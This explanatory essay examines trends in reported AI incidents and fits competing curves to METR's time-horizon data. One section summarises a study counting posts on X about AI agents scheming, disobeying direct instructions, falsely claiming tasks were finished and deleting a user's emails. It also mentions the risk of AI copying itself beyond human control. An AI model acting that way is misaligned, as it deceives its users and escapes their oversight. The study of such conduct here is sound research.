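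The main argument against the finding is that underreporting may be growing. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that this is the dominant bias in the AI Incident Database, stronger than the extra reports that come with media attention. For harm per use to have stayed constant, the chance of reporting (r) would have had to fall to a fifth of its 2023 level within two years. Such a large fall is not absurd for a database that records a tiny fraction of events. In the chatbot example, two entries in 2024 stood for an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations. Editors can also review only a limited number of submissions, so if harm grows faster than their capacity, r must fall even when public interest does not.

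A single company's own figures avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by 12%, far less than the overall index suggests for a single year. But a company that improves its detection will find more violations per message even if users behave no worse. Many of the actions also prevented harm, so they are a poor measure of harm that occurred.

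In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Surveys don't depend on news coverage, but they miss failures that managers don't know about or won't admit.

AI use has probably grown faster than recorded incidents, but the evidence does not show how much of the gap comes from safer systems and how much from unreported harm. The chatbot case suggests that reporting can also become more likely, so a single correction factor for the whole database would be wrong for many of its incidents.

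### The 2025 forecast from OECD data

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, January 2025) gives three forecasts of monthly AI incidents, based on OECD data from January 2018 to October 2024. The count averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The forecasts use exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its past values and gives recent ones the most weight. The forecast need not be an exponential curve, despite the method's name.

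In the worst case, with unchecked adoption of AI, incidents exceed 2,500 a month by 2030. In the middle case they reach about 1,000, and in the best case, with strong regulation, incidents decline after 2025. Exponential smoothing uses only past counts, so the link between each curve and a level of regulation is an assumption.

The worst case, 2,500 a month by 2030, is also surprisingly mild. The count grew by about 80% a year between mid-2018 and late 2023, from 20 a month to 500. Reaching 2,500 by 2030 takes growth of only about 30% a year from the 500, or 20% from the peak. A power law counted from 2012 and drawn through the 2018 and 2023 figures gives about 4,500 a month at the start of 2030, and an exponential through the same figures gives almost 20,000. Standard curves can therefore produce numbers far above 2,500, although these two are not better forecasts.

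Stanford HAI's figure of 435 incidents for January 2026 cannot be compared with the earlier peak of 844 from Cebrian and colleagues, because Stanford HAI searched only for incidents, while Cebrian and colleagues counted incidents and hazards together. The apparent fall of about half is therefore not evidence for the best case. Stanford HAI describes a sharp increase on its narrower measure, and Mengesha and colleagues show the combined series rising as well.

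A fair test would need the combined series for 2026 and later, collected in the same way as before. Even then, the three scenarios together would be hard to refute, because they range from fewer incidents than today to more than 2,500 a month. Almost any outcome by 2030 will be close to one of them or between two.

### Misbehaving AI agents reported on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) report a much steeper trend. They searched the social network X, where people post screenshots of conversations with AI systems, for cases of scheming. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as disobeying a direct instruction or lying about having finished a task.

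The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model made by Anthropic, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Posts that scored 5 or more qualified, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. The first month had 65 incidents and the last had 319, 4.9 times as many.

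The midpoints of those two months are about 120 days apart, so incidents grew by roughly 50% a month. Two monthly counts can't determine the shape of the curve. If growth continued at that rate, incidents would multiply by about 125 in a year, to some 40,000 a month. A power law with an exponent of 1.2, with time measured from a month before the collection began, fits the same two counts but rises only fourfold over the next year.

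The number of posts also limits how long incidents can keep growing this fast. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, so the share that yielded a separate qualifying incident rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. If incidents and posts kept growing at these rates, that share would reach 100% in about 19 months. The incident curve would have to slow by autumn 2027 at the latest, unless people began to post far more about misbehaving AI.

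Shaffer Shane and colleagues used the number of screened posts to check whether incidents rose only because people discussed AI more. They also counted posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction, which increased 1.3-fold. Incidents rose much faster than either count, so more posting about AI cannot explain most of the growth. Viral stories cannot explain it either, because repeated posts about one event counted as a single incident, as with the 112 posts about an agent that deleted a user's emails. The same model scored every post, so the standard did not drift from month to month, and statistical tests make chance an implausible explanation.

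These controls deal with part of r, the chance of reporting, but they don't rule out a change in the kind of posts people write. As more programmers used agents, they may have posted more screenshots with clear evidence and fewer vague complaints, and the study only included posts with images or shared conversations. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, so slightly better screenshots could have moved many cases over the threshold.

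The controls also do not account for U, the amount of use. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and several companies released models better suited to agent work during the same months. If AI use in general grew at the pace of the insurance paper's index, it would have risen about 1.6-fold in 120 days, and use of agents may well have grown much faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more agents, heavier use of them or different reporting habits could account for the increase. To tell whether an agent had become more likely to misbehave on a given task, they would need to know how many tasks gave agents a chance to misbehave but ended without misbehavior, and posts on X cannot provide that number.

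## Curves fitted to AI task length in 2025

Incident counts include only harm that has already happened and been reported, so forecasters who want an earlier sign of danger often track what AI systems can do instead. One measure they use is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself is usually much faster.

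*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) connects time horizons to risk because an AI system that can carry out long, complex projects without help might be able to develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control. Forecasters also use the trend to estimate when AI could do the work of the programmers who build it, which might speed up progress. But a time horizon measures capability, not harm, so horizons could double in a year when incidents fell because companies guarded their models better.

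### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's 170 tasks range from single-step questions that take a person a second or two to software projects that take around 30 hours. Specialists attempted most of them, and METR used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Its researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure, with no partial credit.

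METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. (In this formula t is a length of time, not a date.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but about 15 minutes at 80%. The two figures imply that β is close to 1, so its odds of success are roughly h/t. On a task that takes a person eight hours, its odds are 59 to 480, which is a success rate of about 11%.

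The length of any horizon depends on whom METR timed. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A constant error of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it changes A in any of the three curves but not the growth rates, exponents or blow-up dates.

An error that varies with task length distorts the trend more. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems whose lengths annotators had estimated. On a sample of the easiest problems, METR's contractors took about 33 minutes per problem, while the annotators had estimated 4. The estimates for problems of one to four hours were nearly right. Underestimating the easy problems made the weaker models' horizons too short. From Claude 3 Opus to OpenAI's o1, both released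 in 2024, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified and sixfold on METR's own tasks.

### METR's exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days, which means it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. They trust the slope more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the horizons together.

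In a long forecast, the slope also matters more than the starting horizon. o1's horizon was 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take 0.6 years longer, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation reaches one month between late 2028 and early 2031.

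The doubling time changes a good deal with the choice of data:

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All METR tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 212 days |
| Without the shortest tasks | 2023 to 2025 | 191 days |
| All METR tasks | 2024 only | 104 days |
| SWE-bench Verified | Late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days |

The result in the last row is probably due largely to the bad time estimates. The third row could mean that growth was speeding up, but it covers a single year and a few models, and Kwa and colleagues found the change hard to tell from noise. They suggest that companies had begun to train models specifically to take long sequences of actions. That could keep growth fast or be a one-time gain.

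In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues report that a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. The hyperbola's exponent was presumably fixed at a low value, since a hyperbola with a large enough exponent is practically an exponential, which fitted well. They also considered, but did not use, three more flexible kinds of curve: a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially; an S-curve; and random-shock models like Roodman's. The exponential already had an R² of at least 0.96 with two parameters, and they had only 11 or 12 frontier models, depending on the version of the paper. They judged that more parameters would probably fit the noise and make forecasts worse.

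This is a good reason to publish an exponential, but it is not evidence that growth is exponential. A double exponential includes the exponential as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. An R² of 0.96 is also unsurprising for a quantity that rises more than a thousandfold. Kwa and colleagues do not expect the exponential to last. An AI system that could do everything expert humans can, whatever the length of the task, would have an infinite horizon. An exponential is finite at every date, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

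### A hyperbola on LessWrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR added it to the series. A user of the discussion forum LessWrong, Valentin2026, then fitted a hyperbola to the horizons in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* (2025):

H = A/(tc − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and t is again the date. The idea came from physics, where some quantities become infinite at a critical point in just this way, and from the hyperbola in world population before 1960. Valentin2026 fixed q at a whole number and let the fit choose the blow-up date, tc. The first three columns below come from the post, with the third converted to days. The last follows from the doubling-time formula for a hyperbola.

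| q | Blow-up date | From a one-month horizon to the blow-up | Next doubling, from GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day | 46 days |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days | 96 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days | 105 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days | 111 days |

By early October 2026, the first two dates had passed. The third is two days after the doomsday date in the 1960 population paper. Valentin2026 also mentions this coincidence.

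The curve with q = 1 failed almost at once. It had already reached infinity when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, but METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under 2 hours to just over 20. A clearly finite result on METR's tasks can rule out a blow-up date that has passed, but no result can confirm one, because the longest tasks take people around 30 hours. A perfect score would show only that the horizon was well beyond that, and couldn't distinguish a month from infinity.

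Valentin2026 used an infinite horizon to mean only that AI could do any task a professional software engineer can, which need not include making research breakthroughs or improving itself.

The squared error kept falling as q rose, so the data alone gave no reason to stop at 3 or 5. Valentin2026 limited q to about 3 on the grounds that critical exponents in physics are usually near 1, and that an AI system that can do a month-long task should be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. It based the second claim on an earlier post by Nikola Jurkovic of METR. Jurkovic replied that he had not meant this. He had said only that a naive extrapolation gives horizons of at least a month by the end of the decade, and that he expected much longer ones. The blow-up dates in 2025 and 2026 therefore came largely from limits on q that rested on an analogy and a misreading.

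### How gjm corrected the comparison

Valentin2026 argued that the hyperbola fitted better. Even with q = 1, its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. Another LessWrong user, gjm, read the code and found that it used different procedures for the two curves.

The code fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons by minimising the squared errors in hours. It fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which keeps proportional errors small instead. Then it compared both curves by their squared errors in hours, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

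The difference is large when a series covers such a wide range. In a fit to raw values, a 10% error on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes counts about as much as a twofold error on Claude 3 Opus's 6 minutes, and an error on GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds at most, hardly counts at all. The fitted curve therefore follows the newest models closely, and all five hyperbolas in the table pass between 2.2 and 2.4 hours at GPT-5's release. An exponential fitted to logarithms gives equal weight to the models from 2019 and 2020, so it can miss the last few points by an hour or more.

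gjm then fitted the exponential to the raw values as well.

| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | raw horizons | 0.209 |
| Exponential | raw horizons | 0.107 |

Under the same procedure, the exponential's error is about half the hyperbola's. An earlier comment by gjm gave 0.141 for the hyperbola, still higher than the exponential's error. When gjm fitted the hyperbola to logarithms, its error was about 6.9, larger than either exponential's. Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed completely and put a notice of the mistake at the top of the post.

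Fitting raw values instead of logarithms also changes the exponential. gjm's raw fit grows at a continuous rate of 184% a year, doubling every 137 days instead of METR's 212. The gap comes partly from the newer models in the series and partly from the extra weight a raw fit gives them. Neither procedure is wrong, but anyone who quotes a doubling time should say which one produced it.

The post's table already pointed towards an exponential. A hyperbola approaches an exponential as q rises, so if the exponential fits best, each increase in q should improve the fit, as it did in the table. The blow-up dates also support an exponential. They move later by 181, 193, 195 and 196 days from one row to the next, close to the trade-off formula's prediction of 1/g years for each increase of 1 in q, which is 198 days at gjm's growth rate. If the steps stay at about that length, the blow-up comes in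 the summer of 2030 for q = 10 and around 2079 for q = 100, with a slightly better fit each time.

gjm's explanation of the exponent contains a slip, though it doesn't affect the comparison of errors. It starts from dH/dt = k·H and says that if progress also speeds up in proportion to H, the result is a hyperbola with q = 1. That is correct, since the equation becomes dH/dt = k·H². It then says that a speed-up in proportion to H² gives q = 2. But in that case dH/dt = k·H³, and the formula q = 1/(m − 1) with m = 3 makes q 1/2. A hyperbola with q = 2 needs growth in proportion to H^1.5, which is weaker feedback than q = 1 requires. The slip matters for anyone who uses q to judge how strongly AI is speeding up its own development. Read gjm's way, the better fits at high q would suggest very strong feedback, when they actually suggest that there is little or none.

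The correction doesn't establish that growth is exponential either. gjm found that a double exponential looked almost identical to the exponential and had a very similar error, but predicted much faster growth. An S-curve looked equally good and had a lower error, partly because it had more parameters, but predicted much slower growth. gjm recommended using the exponential for short extrapolations and being extremely cautious about longer ones.

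### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

A forecast can also assume a hyperbola without fitting one to data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Alongside it, the group published a model of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineers at the leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends METR's trend, using the 80% horizon, and gives 45% weight to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

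If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. All of them together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. The model's typical first doubling was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

This curve is a hyperbola. At the start, the time left before the blow-up is 10T, and after n doublings it is 10T × 0.9^n. Every time the remaining time shrinks to 0.9 of its previous length, the horizon doubles. For a hyperbola, that requires (1/0.9)^q = 2, so

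q = ln 2/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 6.6.

The same calculation turns any other rate of shrinkage into an exponent.

| Each doubling takes | q | Blow-up, in multiples of the first doubling | If the first doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% less time | 1 | 2 | 9 months |
| 30% less | 1.9 | 3.3 | 15 months |
| 15% less | 4.3 | 6.7 | 30 months |
| 10% less | 6.6 | 10 | 45 months |
| 8% less | 8.3 | 12.5 | 56 months |
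| 5% less | 13.5 | 20 | 90 months |
| the same time | exponential | never | never |

If each doubling takes ten per cent less time than the last, the curve blows up in less than four years. It stays close to an exponential over the first few doublings, and its exponent of 6.6 is higher than any in the LessWrong table. The AI 2027 model brings the blow-up date even closer, because it measures the doublings in months of progress at the 2024 pace and then has AI speed up the research.

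### Objections and replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. titotal objected that the blow-up date depends only on the length of the first doubling and how quickly later doublings shorten, not on the current horizon. A reader who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got mid-2026 as the most likely arrival time for a superhuman coder.

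*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed alone. The difficulty of the next doubling, it argues, depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower horizon would also mean a longer first doubling. On the forecasters' hyperbola, a model with a horizon of one millisecond would need three years for its next doubling, and the blow-up would be 30 years away. This successfully defends the curve, but it also means that the first doubling time and the horizon have to come from the same point on the curve, which makes a wrong estimate of either more serious.

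titotal also objected to what the curve implies near its end. With the model's typical values, the 80% horizon rises from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies could not add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the gain could not come from AI doing the research, because the model accounts for that separately. The forecasters do not claim that their curve is exactly right, and they stop using it once it reaches the horizon they think a superhuman coder needs. One of them put that at ten years and another at a month and a half. For the lower threshold, the last few doublings never matter.

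titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's horizons, and they matched the data about equally well. The first was the AI 2027 curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last; the fit set this reduction at 8.4%. In the second, growth also speeds up, but the horizon stays finite. By 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second. The forecasters fully accepted that the past data could not settle the argument.

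Run backwards, the model implied that AI had slowed research in the past, with progress in 2022 at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. The forecasters traced this to a bug, and fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Combined with corrections from another critic (Peter Johnson) and a few of their own, the fix moved the median under one forecaster's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. After the fix, the model's shrinking doubling times matched METR's older data much better, but the forecasters attributed this largely to luck, since they had not looked at that comparison before publishing.

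A graph that the project had shared widely had a similar problem. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and titotal established that the model had not produced the curve. The forecasters later found that the code behind the graph shortened each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon by 15%. Raising the logarithm from 2 to 4 takes far more growth than doubling the horizon once, so the plotted curve differed from the one described in the caption. The plotted curve was steeper in 2025 but reached about the same place by early 2027. Readers compared new models with it for several months.

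### Reasons that do not come from the data

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters say that the past data give little evidence that doubling times are shrinking. They rely on two arguments about the future, which they now think justify giving shrinking doubling times more than the original 45% weight.

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is METR's own. An AI system much better than people at every kind of coding would succeed at tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of progress, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. Eli Lifland, who wrote this part of the reply, concedes that success might instead fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would leave the horizon enormous but finite. He thinks this is less likely.

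Lifland's other argument is that later doublings should come more easily because they rely on skills that carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs for each new kind of task, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. titotal suspects that later doublings will be harder for language models, because examples and tutorials are plentiful for short tasks and rare for year-long projects.

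The argument from infinite horizons is a good one if AI comes to outperform people at tasks of every length, but it falls well short of supporting the forecast. Growth could stay exponential for years and then speed up sharply near the end. Lifland allows for this but thinks a gradual change is more likely. Neither argument establishes how fast doubling times shrink or when they start to.

Lifland tried to estimate the rate from his own experience of programming. Before working out what his answers would imply, he judged how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks. His answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. The same comparison between weeks and years gave 30%. In the table above, these rates correspond to a q of about 9.6 at short horizons and 1.9 at long ones, so no single hyperbola fits his intuitions. He found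 no better curve that was equally simple, and the project's successor model keeps the constant rate, with a typical shrinkage of 8%.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, accepts that horizons will probably grow faster than exponentially eventually. But he points out that there is little data to set the parameter that controls this in the successor model, and that changing it alone can move the model's date for the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a pure exponential gives 2035 with his own settings, and that the model also allows doublings to get slower, which could delay the date indefinitely.

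New measurements are slow to narrow down the date of the blow-up. By late 2025 the forecasters expected the next doubling to take 5.5 to 6 months. If it takes 5.75 months and each later doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, the blow-up is 6 years away, leaving aside any speed-up from AI research. If the shrinkage is 5%, it is 9.6 years away. Yet the first four doublings, a 16-fold increase, take 20.4 months in the first case and 21.3 in the second, so an observer would have to date the end of the fourth doubling to within a few weeks to tell them apart. Kwa puts the usual error in a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, which is roughly five months of progress at this pace.

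## What the 2026 data and reanalyses could decide

In 2025, people argued about how to extend a curve beyond the dozen or so models that had been measured. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of measurements that used 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Forecasters soon fitted new curves to the data, including a power law and an S-curve, but their results still depended heavily on which models came first and last in the series.

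### The first year in the series

An exponential fit doesn't require an anchor year, but if the real growth rate has changed, the fit gives an average rate that depends on the first year included. METR (2026) gives doubling times for three starting years. The last column below extrapolates at each of the new rates from Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes when Anthropic released it in late November 2025.

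| Data from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years, new tasks | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13 times | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48 times | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300 times | 124 hours |

An analyst who fits data from 2024 onward expects 23 times as much growth over two years as one who fits data from 2019 onward. The later start leaves out the years of slower growth, but it also leaves fewer models to fit. Even for data since 2023, METR's 95% range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth by a factor of 23 to 114 over two years.

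Changing the tasks also made recent growth look faster. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and this steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old horizons for models released before 2023.

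In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose between these rates to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that by March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She decided that her forecast was much too conservative.

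She may well have been right, but that single comparison is weak evidence. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end equals the January estimate for Opus 4.5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues more generally that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. Even the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, overlap substantially.

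### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

If the horizon switched from one exponential to a steeper one in 2024, its history gives no reason to expect growth to speed up again. But if the growth rate has been rising all along, the next doublings should take less time than the last ones.

Some evidence supports a single switch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, dates a change of slope in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to April 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the new data, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing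 power. A company can't multiply its spending on an item several times over once that item is a large part of its budget.

A smooth curve can make a single change in growth rate look like continuing acceleration. Suppose the horizon grew threefold a year from April 2019 to April 2024, then tenfold a year until April 2026. A parabola fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, with the data spread evenly over the seven years, typically misses by about 24% and never by more than a factor of 1.7. The fit looks good because METR's estimate for a single model is usually uncertain by a factor of two. But a parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, so the curve spreads the 2024 change over the whole series and projects further acceleration after 2026.

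| Date | Actual doubling time | Doubling time on the parabola |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 230 days | 316 days |
| April 2026 | 110 days | 121 days |
| April 2030 | 110 days, if growth stays tenfold | 86 days |
| April 2034 | 110 days, if growth stays tenfold | 66 days |

In this example, the horizon has followed an exponential since 2024, and by 2034 the parabola is more than a hundred times as high as that exponential. Dropping the data from before April 2024 and checking whether the rest still bends upward would not reveal the mistake. Over the remaining two years, the parabola's bend lowers the middle of the series by only about 11% relative to a straight line, which is too small to detect when measurements have errors of a factor of two.

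The change of slope might also come from how researchers build benchmarks. *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that benchmarks depend on the models that exist when people write them. Epoch's index and METR's horizons could therefore share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 would not count as two independent findings. A METR researcher confirms part of this in a METR note on the limits of time horizons, explaining that the organization mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years.

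### A power law in ability

The most careful 2026 comparison of curves is *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. The latest AI model included is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The method comes from exam marking. Each AI model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Average difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need to do a task. Individual tasks vary widely around that average. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is about as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

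Ability is therefore measured on a logarithmic scale. Each equal rise in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so the reanalysis's straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. It doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

The power law applies to ability as well. With H for the horizon, it has the form

log H = a + b(t − t0)^α

where a and b are constants. The growth rate of the horizon is the slope of this expression, αb(t − t0)^(α − 1). With α above 1, the growth rate rises, and the fit favoured values above 1. A power law in the horizon itself always has a falling growth rate. "AI progress follows a power law" can therefore mean that doublings are getting shorter or that they are getting longer, depending on whether the writer means ability or the horizon. (The curve for ability still gives a finite horizon at every date, unlike a hyperbola.)

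The other two curves for ability were a quadratic, which also makes growth speed up, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their average errors in predicting success or failure were nearly identical. But their forecasts differ by years. The next table gives the average date at which the horizon reaches two lengths, one of which is 125 years, a threshold for an automated coder associated with the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

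| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | |

Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. Each doubling takes 4.3 months on the straight line, compared with an average of 2.7 months on the power law and 2.4 on the quadratic. Each range is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The ranges are also too narrow because the estimated human times are treated as exact, a limitation noted in the post.

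The reanalysis also tried a curve with a blow-up date, but the data hardly changed the prior for that date. Someone who expected a blow-up around 2030 before the analysis would still expect it around 2030 afterward, and the same is true for 2045. This agrees with the degenerate fits described earlier, but a Bayesian analysis makes the problem easier to see because the reader can compare the range of likely dates before and after.

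A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 might separate the curves, and guessed that a straight line or a power law with a slightly rising growth rate would do best over the whole period. Adding the older models to the post's comparison brought the scores even closer together, to within about 3 points. The early models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve matched well. The simplest description of a one-time change in 2024 is two straight lines joined at a break, which the post mentions as an obvious alternative but doesn't fit.

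Later models could help distinguish between the fitted curves. On the average dates in the table, the quadratic reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the straight line does. At that point the straight line is still 2.3 doublings behind, a factor of five. This gap is larger than the usual error in a model's horizon, so it might be possible to choose between the two curves by late 2027, if METR has long enough tasks by then.

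The post's title also claims that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. For a random task of a given length, the post puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, against METR's 15. This claim is less secure, because Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty. The dispute has little effect on the dates. Using random tasks instead of typical ones delays a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 10 to 20 months, because it lowers the whole curve without changing its slope much.

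### An S-curve past its turning point

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model of November 2025, and fitted

H = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − ti)))

where C is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and ti is the inflection point, at which the increases stop getting larger and begin to shrink. Kwa and colleagues had found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025.

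Ge and colleagues fitted the raw horizons, so the newest models dominated the result. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so the comparison has the same flaw as a LessWrong post's comparison of a hyperbola with an exponential the year before. Unlike that post, Ge and colleagues openly acknowledge that their comparison is unfair.

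The curve's ceiling was easier to test. An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have passed through about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, so its ceiling is a little above three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in the study. METR's original estimate for it, nearly five hours, was well above the ceiling, but the range around that estimate extended below the ceiling. The estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, was clearly above the ceiling, since even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, exceeded it. The new tasks can't explain the gap, because they raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and for GPT-5 by 55%, while 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling.

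FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American policy institute, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, and called the paper effectively debunked. The new horizons rule out the published curve but not S-curves in general, because anyone can refit one with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. Estimating an S-curve's ceiling before growth slows is as hard as estimating a hyperbola's blow-up date before the blow-up.

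Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which calculates a system's horizon by multiplying the ability of the basic language model by the gain from training it to reason in steps before answering, an approach OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

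Ge and colleagues' S-curve model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with two exponentials in place of the S-curves. They take the difference as a sign that S-curves are more plausible within their model. The 2,875 figure is suspicious because the two-exponential version includes METR's single exponential as the special case where the gain from reasoning is negligible. Its error could not be eight times that of the single exponential if both fits had minimised the same quantity. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons in minutes.

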